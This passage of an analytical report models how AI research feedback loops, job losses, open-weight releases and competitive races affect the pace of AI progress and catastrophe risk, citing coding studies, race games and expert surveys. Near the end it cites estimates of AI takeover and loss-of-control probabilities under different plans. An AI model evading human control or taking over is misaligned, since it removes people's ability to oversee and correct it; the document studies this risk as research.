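| Job losses lead governments to restrict AI | Slower, in the countries that restrict it | Unknown |

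The delays are rough judgements. Cunningham and colleagues put both accelerating paths into equations but discuss political resistance only in words. Their model takes human labour as given, so a shortage of trained people cannot arise in it.

### Does AI replace researchers or depend on them?

Leading laboratories have doubled or tripled their staff each year while handing more of the work to AI. The calibration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows a rough estimate of how much this hiring matters. It assumes that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, and the paper cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people also account for a third of research effort, stopping all hiring would cut the logarithmic growth of that effort by a third, and efficiency would eventually grow 2.1-fold a year instead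 of threefold. This illustrative calculation leaves out any work that AI would do in place of the people not hired.

Cunningham and colleagues hold the number of people constant to test whether AI progress could speed up without more people. The laboratory in their model therefore has the same number of researchers whether AI makes them redundant or more valuable.

How much AI speeds up AI research depends on whether it can replace researchers or only complements them. If it only complements them, adding more AI helps less and less while the number of researchers stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues think people could become a bottleneck if agents can do only parts of the research process, for example because they lack research taste. Data and compute could also become bottlenecks.

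In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence that more agents cannot yet replace more researchers.

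Studies of ordinary programmers are much larger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally check before accepting.

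The company almost exactly reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To separate AI's contribution from other changes, the researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI with colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI increased pull requests 1.46-fold. The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted estimate an average effect of 14% to 18%, and neither figure is significant at the usual 5% level.

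The extra code needed review, and each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals of faulty changes did not become more common, which is reassuring but is little evidence about problems that take longer to appear. The company avoided a human bottleneck partly by reducing human checking. A laboratory could do the same with the code that trains its models, but it would then understand those models somewhat less well.

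*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra code becomes finished software. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, and matches each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

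| Measure of output | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of production stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here for simplicity, output $Y$ at one stage is

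$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is what AI delivers and $H$ is human effort. If both start at 1, doubling $X$ raises output by 21%. Increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%, and even unlimited AI output cannot do better than that. Further gains require more human effort or AI that can take over the next stage as well.

The researchers also found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. AI research may have fewer stages than commercial software, and a laboratory does not have to find customers for an internal experiment. Still, lines of code on GitHub rose far more than output at later stages of software production. That is a reason for caution about measures such as Anthropic's report, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that its engineers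 merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

### How close is the core loop to the threshold?

To use published data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a product of three quantities:

$$r \times u \times s > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research, which they set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to triple each year.
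- $u$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- $s$ is the number of index points gained per unit of logarithmic growth in algorithmic efficiency. They use 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

With these values, $u$ must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make the company's research more than about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

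The estimate starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported a fourfold gain from using AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

The core loop therefore supplies about 0.6 of the required 1. If algorithmic efficiency triples, the 7 extra points, at 9% per point, multiply research effort by about 1.85, which eventually multiplies efficiency by the same factor. That gain raises effort by a factor of only 1.4, and the next round raises it by about 1.2, so the effect fades.

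Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also applies to tasks that people do, which are only part of research. If those tasks make up a third of research effort, speeding them up fourfold raises the total only about 1.6-fold, and the core loop contributes 0.2.

The return to research is just as uncertain. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 estimate for the first stage of training. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whom they also cite, estimates that all methods together raise efficiency tenfold a year, which would raise $r$ to 2.1. The table gives an illustrative calculation of the core loop's strength under both rates, applying each speed-up to the same 16 points.

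| Multiple of research effort over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (releases in Demirer and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1.46 (pull requests in He and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 2 (top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers) | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 (Anthropic's engineers) | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop crosses the threshold only under the most generous assumptions, which are hard to reconcile with one another. At 6.5 points per unit, a tenfold rise in efficiency and a threefold rise in compute each year would raise the index by about 22 points a year, about twice OpenAI's pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The measured efficiency gains may be too high, or they may raise capability less than extra compute does.

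All of these figures are averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by its internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests the agents have become more useful, but it also means research effort is growing faster than the calibration assumes. Unless efficiency is growing faster too, the return to research is below 1, and each new model has to help more to sustain the feedback loop.

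### Can revenue supply the rest?

If the core loop supplies 0.6, the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for the loops together, but they leave estimating it to future work. With the simplifications of their calibration, their condition becomes

$$\underbrace{r\,u\,s}_{\text{core loop}}+\underbrace{m\,(s+d)}_{\text{training compute and data}}+\underbrace{m\,s\,r\,k}_{\text{compute for research}}>1$$

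Here $m$ is the proportional rise in income from one more index point, $d$ is the points gained from a proportional rise in data, and $k$ is the share of research effort that consists of compute. The second term covers spending on larger training runs and more data, which improve the next model directly. The third covers spending on experiments and AI agents, which find better methods. All the terms are positive, so even a weak economic loop helps the core loop reach the threshold.

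The following arithmetic is illustrative. With $r=1$, $s=6.5$, two-thirds of research effort coming from compute, and no allowance for data, the two economic terms add up to

$$6.5\,m+6.5\times\tfrac23\,m\approx 10.8\,m.$$

To reach 0.4, each index point would have to raise income by about 3.7% ($m$). If the core loop supplies only 0.3, each point would have to raise it by about 6.5%.

The answer depends on whose income pays for the chips. For the economy as a whole, output growth of 4% per index point is far out of reach. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the index gains a point a month, that is about 0.02% per point, and the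 economic terms come to roughly 0.002.

The feedback is different for a single laboratory. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, according to Epoch AI, which is around 9% per index point if the index gains one point a month. If better models caused about 40% of this growth, the loops together would reach the threshold. With a core loop of 0.3, better models would have to cause about 70% of the growth to reach it.

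That condition is surprisingly easy to meet, but it could be misleading for several reasons. Revenue also grows when new customers discover the models or a company hires more salespeople, and one laboratory's added revenue may come at a rival's expense. The condition assumes that doubling income doubles the additions to compute, which is reasonable for one firm but not when every firm bids for the same chips. Laboratories also pay for much of their compute with investors' money, so their budgets follow expectations more closely than sales. Unlike *GATE*, the formula includes no delay for building chip factories.

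The arithmetic implies that $m$ deserves as much attention as AI's help to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues would like to know how a laboratory's cost of raising money changes when its models improve, which would be a closer measure of $m$ than revenue alone.

An AI company's revenue can also grow faster than its customers' output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold in the same period, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Anthropic received the money at once, but whether such spending continues will depend on what customers get for it. The slow growth of releases in the GitHub data is a reason to doubt that it will.

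Money can even move from wages to chips without any change in output. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 a year with AI services that cost $10,000. The firm produces as much as before, so national output stays the same, but the AI company has $10,000 more to spend. Household incomes fall, at least until the clerk finds another job.

The size of these effects depends on what kind of capability improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI that gets better at speeding up training code could strengthen the core loop but earn little elsewhere. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports very different results from two tests of AI's ability to do people's work. On OpenAI's test of professional tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a professional's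 83% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that take people several days, the best system in March 2026 completed about 4% to a human standard. If an AI does well on single tasks but badly on whole projects, its developer can sell many subscriptions before the AI replaces many workers.

### Will there be fewer researchers later?

Many people learn a profession by doing its simpler tasks under supervision, and these are the tasks that AI does best. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to see whether jobs made up of these tasks are disappearing. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees at the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do.

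Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay has changed much less than employment.

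Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap between more and less exposed occupations shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. These occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or control for remote work. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and absent where they mostly use it as an aid, a pattern that a rise in interest rates would not produce.

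Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of early-career workers fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI. But hiring dropped immediately, and few employers can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks, so some other cause probably contributed.

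Remote work is one possible explanation for the fall in junior hiring, because it makes beginners harder to train. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming argues that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

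Unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and 42% of them were in jobs that do not normally need a degree, according to New York Fed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). But a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase relative to other workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed to AI. A weak job market for all young people could explain the rise in youth unemployment, but it would not explain why the exposed occupations fell behind the others.

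The evidence on employers' hiring plans is clearer, although actual hiring may differ. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a significantly larger reduction for beginners. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that firms would want more experienced staff to supervise AI.

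They also ran an experiment in which each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity, either for standardised tasks or for tasks that require judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about the complex tasks were less willing to use AI in place of a new entry-level employee, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. So beginners' protection depends on the content of the job. Firms could keep training people by giving them harder work earlier, but they might also start to expect applicants to have those skills already. Universities would then have to provide the training, or it would not happen. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop the experienced workers they still want, but their survey does not answer this.

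These figures do not include AI researchers, so the size of the effect on them is unmeasured. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because programmers who cannot find other work may move into AI research.

Even a large loss of beginners would matter little at present. Suppose it permanently left laboratories with 19% fewer researchers than they would otherwise have had. A laboratory whose staff grows 2.5-fold a year would reach any given size less than three months late. If staff grew by 20% a year, the delay would be 14 months. These figures are illustrative, but they show that missing beginners would hold research back mainly in a mature field where hiring had slowed.

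A graduate who failed to find a first job in 2024 would probably not have led research projects before the end of the decade. If AI does most research by then, losing such graduates will make little difference to the pace of research. But if AI still complements human workers, as the coding studies suggest it does now, experienced people will be the scarce input, and laboratories may find that other firms have stopped training them.

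### Would job losses lead to limits on AI?

Local opposition already blocks some of the data centres that AI research needs. Besides the cancellations in early 2026, Cunningham and colleagues cite $85 billion of American data-centre projects cancelled over three years. These cancellations are evidence that politics can limit compute, but they don't show that job losses sway voters, because people also object to data centres over noise, water use and electricity prices.

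Surveys of general attitudes also cannot show how opinion would change if unemployment rose. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a survey of 47,000 adults in 47 countries, in which 35% of Americans thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 69% of Chinese and 74% of Nigerian respondents. If such attitudes shape policy, a backlash would slow research sooner in the United States than in China. However, the survey question covered all of AI's benefits and risks, not unemployment alone.

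Experts disagree about whether unemployment will rise that much. Tawil sorts them into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of office work within about ten years. The "patient" think that unreliable systems and slow-moving organisations will spread the change over several decades. The "excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys. Only the alarmed view implies a sudden shock that might lead to emergency laws, and AI companies would also earn the most from automation in that case. That revenue would pay for more chips, while the job losses would give governments a reason to limit them.

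Job losses have been hard to see so far. Hiring fewer graduates doesn't create crowds of laid-off workers, and the ADP records show no general fall in employment. This may explain why the political debate about AI and jobs still consists mostly of warnings. Dario Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and a report from Senator Bernie Sanders's office said it could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. At the time of Tawil's paper, in April 2026, American policy was to speed up AI development and adoption, partly to stay ahead of China.

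None of these studies estimates how the number of lost jobs relates to the pace of AI research. A formal model of how job losses could slow research through political restrictions would need to estimate at least how much job losses increase support for restrictions and how much those restrictions cut compute or research. The available evidence provides neither estimate.

The consequences of a given restriction are easier to work out. In the same calibration, if public opposition held the growth in chips for training and experiments to a doubling each year instead of a tripling, research on algorithms would slow too, because two-thirds of research effort comes from compute. Efficiency would grow about 2.3-fold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute would grow 4.6-fold instead of ninefold, which would slow the rise in capability by about 30%. Limits on how customers use AI would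 act more slowly, because they would reduce laboratories' revenue before they reduced the number of chips.

Governments could also respond by helping people who lose their jobs. Tawil recommends trial programmes of practical training and of wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. If these programmes worked, they would remove one reason to restrict AI, and research would probably go faster than without them.

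## How far do risk estimates move when the channels are combined?

Job losses, open models and rivalry act at the same time, and each can strengthen or weaken the others. Adding open releases to Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race gives a first idea of how much combining channels can matter. In that game, each team knows the other's capability, and the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, capped at complete safety.

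### Open releases in a two-team race

Suppose the follower builds on open-weight models and this halves the leader's lead, whatever its size. The leader's safety then falls from $\Delta/e$ to $\Delta/(2e)$, as it would if enmity doubled.

Two teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1 are on average 1/3 apart. At an enmity of 1, the leader's average safety is therefore 1/3, and the probability of a disaster is 2/3. A release that halves the lead cuts the average safety to 1/6 and raises the probability to 5/6, an increase of 17 percentage points. At an enmity of 0.5, the same release raises the probability from 5/12 to 2/3, an increase of 25 points.

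Open models may also make winning less valuable. A team that loses can still use a system almost as good as the winner's, so it minds losing less, and enmity falls. If the lead and enmity both halve, the two changes cancel, but if enmity falls further, the race becomes safer than it was before the release. For example, if enmity falls from 1 to 0.25 while the lead halves, the probability drops from 67% to 42%.

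| Enmity | Disaster probability, full lead | Disaster probability, half the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 42% |

The risk estimate in Gan's model is similarly sensitive to the value of winning. If the commercial prize falls from half to a quarter of what is at stake for the laboratories, the share of compute they put into capability research falls from 50% to about 8%, and the probability of a disaster falls from 75% to 49%. Halving the advantage of arriving early has the same effect.

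Enmity would probably not fall that far. Customers were still paying several times as much for closed models in 2025, so open releases had not removed the commercial prize. Governments may care even less about access to a published model. Anthropic argues that a good outcome depends partly on where developers build the most capable systems first, because the political system there will shape the rules for using AI. A government that believes this has little reason to worry less about its rivals just because it can download an older model. The reversal is therefore more plausible between companies than between states.

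The two models give opposite results when sharing is complete. In the 2013 game, if a follower always matches the leader's capability, the leader has no lead, so it takes no precautions and a disaster is certain. In Gan's model, publishing every finding immediately lowers the probability of a disaster from 75% to 6%.

The difference comes from what a team gains by rushing. In the 2013 game, a team that drops its precautions still gets ahead, since only skill has spread. In Gan's model, the results of rushing also reach everyone, so rushing gives no team a lead. Each laboratory also bears all the danger its research adds, because that research moves the frontier for all of them. Real releases come months late, so they are closer to a halved lead than to Gan's ideal case.

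### How the channels change one another

The example sets the size of the lead and the strength of the rivalry separately, but rivalry also influences who publishes weights. According to the State of AI Report, the American AI Action Plan describes open models as strategically valuable for innovation, academic research and worldwide adoption. DeepSeek R1 let a Chinese company reach developers everywhere without first building a sales network. A trailing developer has the most to gain from releasing weights, because it gives up less revenue and may weaken the leader.

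Enmity and diffusion may therefore rise together. If enmity goes from 0.5 to 1, the probability of a disaster in the two-team race rises from 42% to 67%. If the stronger rivalry also makes followers publish enough to halve the lead, it rises to 83%. A forecaster who fixes the lag of open models in advance would miss the last 16 or 17 percentage points of that increase.

#### Rivalry and the response to job losses

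Fear of falling behind can also stop governments from responding to job losses. In an earlier illustration, limiting chip growth to a doubling each year instead of a tripling slowed the rise in AI capability by about 30%. Suppose a government has a 40% chance of imposing this limit if it has no rival, but only a 10% chance if it fears one. The expected slowdown then falls from 12% to 3%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a model with both job losses and rivalry could predict almost no political slowdown even if unemployment were high.

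How much of this fear is justified depends on the policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would reduce it by perhaps 1–2%. A limit on chips would reduce it far more. If the United States doubled its compute each year while China tripled its own, the tenfold advantage would disappear in less than six years. Competition with China is therefore a weak objection to the rules that safety advocates now propose, but a stronger one to a lasting national limit on compute.

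#### Pausing while others follow

A country that pauses alone gains time only until a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

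The result changes with the speed of diffusion. The table solves the paper's equation for two other rates and leaves everything else the same.

| Share of the gap that diffusion closes each month | Time to catch a paused leader |
|---|---|
| None | About 20 months |
| 10.6% (the paper's value) | 12 months |
| 21.3% | About 9 months |

If open releases doubled the rate, a unilateral pause would therefore gain about a quarter less time. The follower's own strength matters more. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

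Diffusion also gives the leader some influence over its rival. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American laboratories would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. This fits the equation, in which a follower that depends mostly on diffusion loses most of its speed when the leader stops. But slowing the leader can still increase the total risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own probability of a disaster but raises the world's, because it slows the leader late in the transition, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

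The timing of a pause matters even without a rival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, considers a pause during which compute keeps growing. The laboratory spends more months with its current system in use, but then passes through the later stages faster because it has more chips. The pause reduces risk if the later months it saves carry more total risk than the months it adds now. In the paper's calculation, the two effects cancel out for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and a later pause raises the risk. Any pause also uses up the developer's lead, which is short if open models follow within months.

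The economic loop weakens a mutual pause between two rivals over time. If AI revenue keeps paying for chips, a country that secretly restarts its research can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a mutual pause to 5.7 months two years later. Countries then need more monitoring to deter cheating, and with the paper's costs the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, or after month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. A forecast that leaves out the economic loop would therefore overestimate how long such an agreement can last.

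### Why results from different models cannot be added

The effect of racing in one model can't simply be added to the effect of open releases in another, because the models measure different things. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster, without saying when. Gan calculates the probability of losing control during a period of fixed technical milestones. Sytsma counts simulations that end with a hundredfold gap in income, and Burtsev reports years to AGI.

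Models of open release add further outputs. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that decides when attackers and defenders each receive a new model. The defenders' welfare depends on the gap between their AI and the attackers', not on how good both are. If both sides get the model at once, the gap stays the same. If defenders get it first, attacks become less frequent. This gap is unrelated to the gap between two laboratories. Weighing less frequent attacks against a higher probability of losing control requires expressing both in the same units.

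*Who Does Withholding Delay?* analyses whether to release a model that already exists. It distinguishes this from earlier work by Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, in which developers choose how open to be while they are still racing. An analysis of finished models leaves out how the expected release of a model could change the race that produces it.

The models also define safety differently. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game between two equal players, safety knowledge accumulates at a fixed rate that neither player controls. In the 2013 game, teams choose their own level of safety, and all the danger comes from that choice. Adding the two results would combine the risk that a race leaves too little time for safety research with the risk that it makes developers ignore what they know.

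Even probabilities of the same event do not simply add up. If one source has a 75% probability of causing a disaster and an independent one has a 25% probability, the probability that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.25 × 0.75, or about 81%, not 100%. If the same haste drives both, they are not independent and the combined probability is different.

Some studies, such as Burtsev's comparison and the British government's scenarios, also change several settings at once, so nobody can tell which change caused the result.

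### Changing one thing at a time

A better test uses a single model and works in four steps:

1. Choose one output, such as the probability that people lose control of an AI system by a stated date.
2. Run the model without any of the channels, then add each one alone.
3. Add the channels in pairs, then all together.
4. Report the whole range, along with the values assumed for each channel.

Testing every combination of the three channels takes eight runs, and the 2013 game is simple enough to work them out by hand. The starting point below is two teams with an enmity of 0.5. The first change raises the number of teams from two to five, because open models make it cheaper to enter the race. The other two halve the lead and the enmity.

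| Changes made | Probability of a disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Five teams | 67% |
| Half the lead | 67% |
| Half the enmity | 23% |
| Five teams, half the lead | 83% |
| Five teams, half the enmity | 45% |
| Half the lead, half the enmity | 42% |
| All three | 67% |

The estimates range from 23% to 83%, although the same open releases could cause all three changes. Adding teams raises the probability by about 26 points on its own, but by only 17 once the lead has halved, because the leader is already taking few precautions. The combined effect of these two changes is therefore smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

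The game doesn't model jobs, but a modeller could represent the political effect of job losses as a change in the lead. If job losses made only the leading country slow down, its lead would shrink as it does under diffusion. With an enmity of 0.5, halving the lead for open models and again for domestic restrictions gives a probability of 83%.

In Gan's model, the probability of a disaster rises from 6% to 75% when three laboratories compete for the commercial prize and each takes into account only a third of the danger it creates. Competition alone raises the probability to 33%, and ignoring the other two-thirds of the danger alone raises it to 12%, so adding the separate increases would suggest about 39%.

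A laboratory weighs the gain from speed against the danger it bears, so bearing only a third of the danger has the same effect as tripling every gain from speed, including the gain from winning the contest. A laboratory in the contest that bears all of the danger accepts a month's delay if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0275. If it bears only a third, the delay has to cut the hazard by at least about 0.083.

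It is misleading to ask what share of the danger comes from competition, because the answer depends on the order in which the channels are removed and on the assumed probability of a disaster. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the difference between racing and a common rule disappears, but if Gan removes the shared danger first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65% when racing carries a 75% probability of a disaster, and 44% when it carries a 25% probability. Anyone who publishes one of these percentages should state both the order and the assumed probability.

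Modellers who combine channels also have to avoid refitting the model after each change. If Gan lengthens the transition from 18 to 36 months and refits the strength of the contest along with the rest of the model, racing still carries a 75% risk. If Gan keeps the strength fixed, the risk falls to 66%. Refitting is reasonable for testing whether a conclusion survives a change in assumptions. But a modeller who added open releases and then refitted the strength of the contest to match the old total would find that open releases made no difference.

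### What experts expect from competition

Expert surveys can cover effects that nobody has modelled, and one large survey includes competition as a separate risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three survey rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 of the experts completed. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds.

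The experts rated 24 risks over a five-year horizon. Each expert judged only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

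The study defines competitive dynamics as an AI race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
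|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics under business as usual is 12.0% to 21.6%. Of these four risks, competitive dynamics falls the most proportionally under mitigations. This is hard to reconcile with Gan's model, in which only a rule that binds everyone removes most of the danger. The experts may have imagined such a rule, or been too optimistic about weaker measures.

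The survey cannot settle this, because its scenarios are one sentence long. Saeri and colleagues kept them brief so that the experts would not fixate on particular numbers, and acknowledge that they probably imagined different policies. The difference of about 10 points is therefore between some unspecified effort and no effort, and does not estimate what would happen if a race stopped.

The categories also overlap. Experts named race pressure as a cause of the most severe risks, so their 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities already includes some effect of competition. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. Inequality and unemployment count as a separate risk, with an 11% probability of a catastrophe even after mitigations, but the experts did not estimate how job losses would affect a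 race. None of the study's seven risk domains is about open releases.

The percentages may be too high as well. Experts on a risk often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. A financial loss of $100 billion is also a much lower threshold than the loss of control in Gan's model, so the 16.6% does not contradict Gan's 75%.

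Forecasts that depend on the speed of AI progress come closer to testing the combined effect. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Both optimists and pessimists among the forecasters reasoned that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

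These forecasts could be used to estimate part of a race's effect on risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that competition raises the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, and that progress is otherwise slow. The risk by 2100 then rises from 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% to 5.2%. This counts only the effect of speed and omits the neglected precautions that cause all the danger in the 2013 game. The two scenarios also don't specify who can download the AI, only what it can do.

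The same survey asked about government restrictions without linking them to the risk of a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute did not report how much safer the experts thought such a restriction would make the world, so the forecast doesn't show how a slowdown would change their risk estimates.

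*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives estimates of the probability of an AI takeover under five plans, ranging from 7% with strong political support for safety to 75% with almost no effort. The plans differ in several ways, including how much staff and compute go to safety, so the 68-point difference does not measure the effect of slowing down by itself.

The AI Futures Project is more explicit about competition. Its example has three leading American companies and a foreign rival six months behind. Gan reports that the project puts the probability of a catastrophe at 75% if the companies go at full speed, and at about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits that risk. These are one group's judgements about losing control of AI, so they leave out criminals' use of published models, and Gan's account of them includes no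 assumption about jobs.
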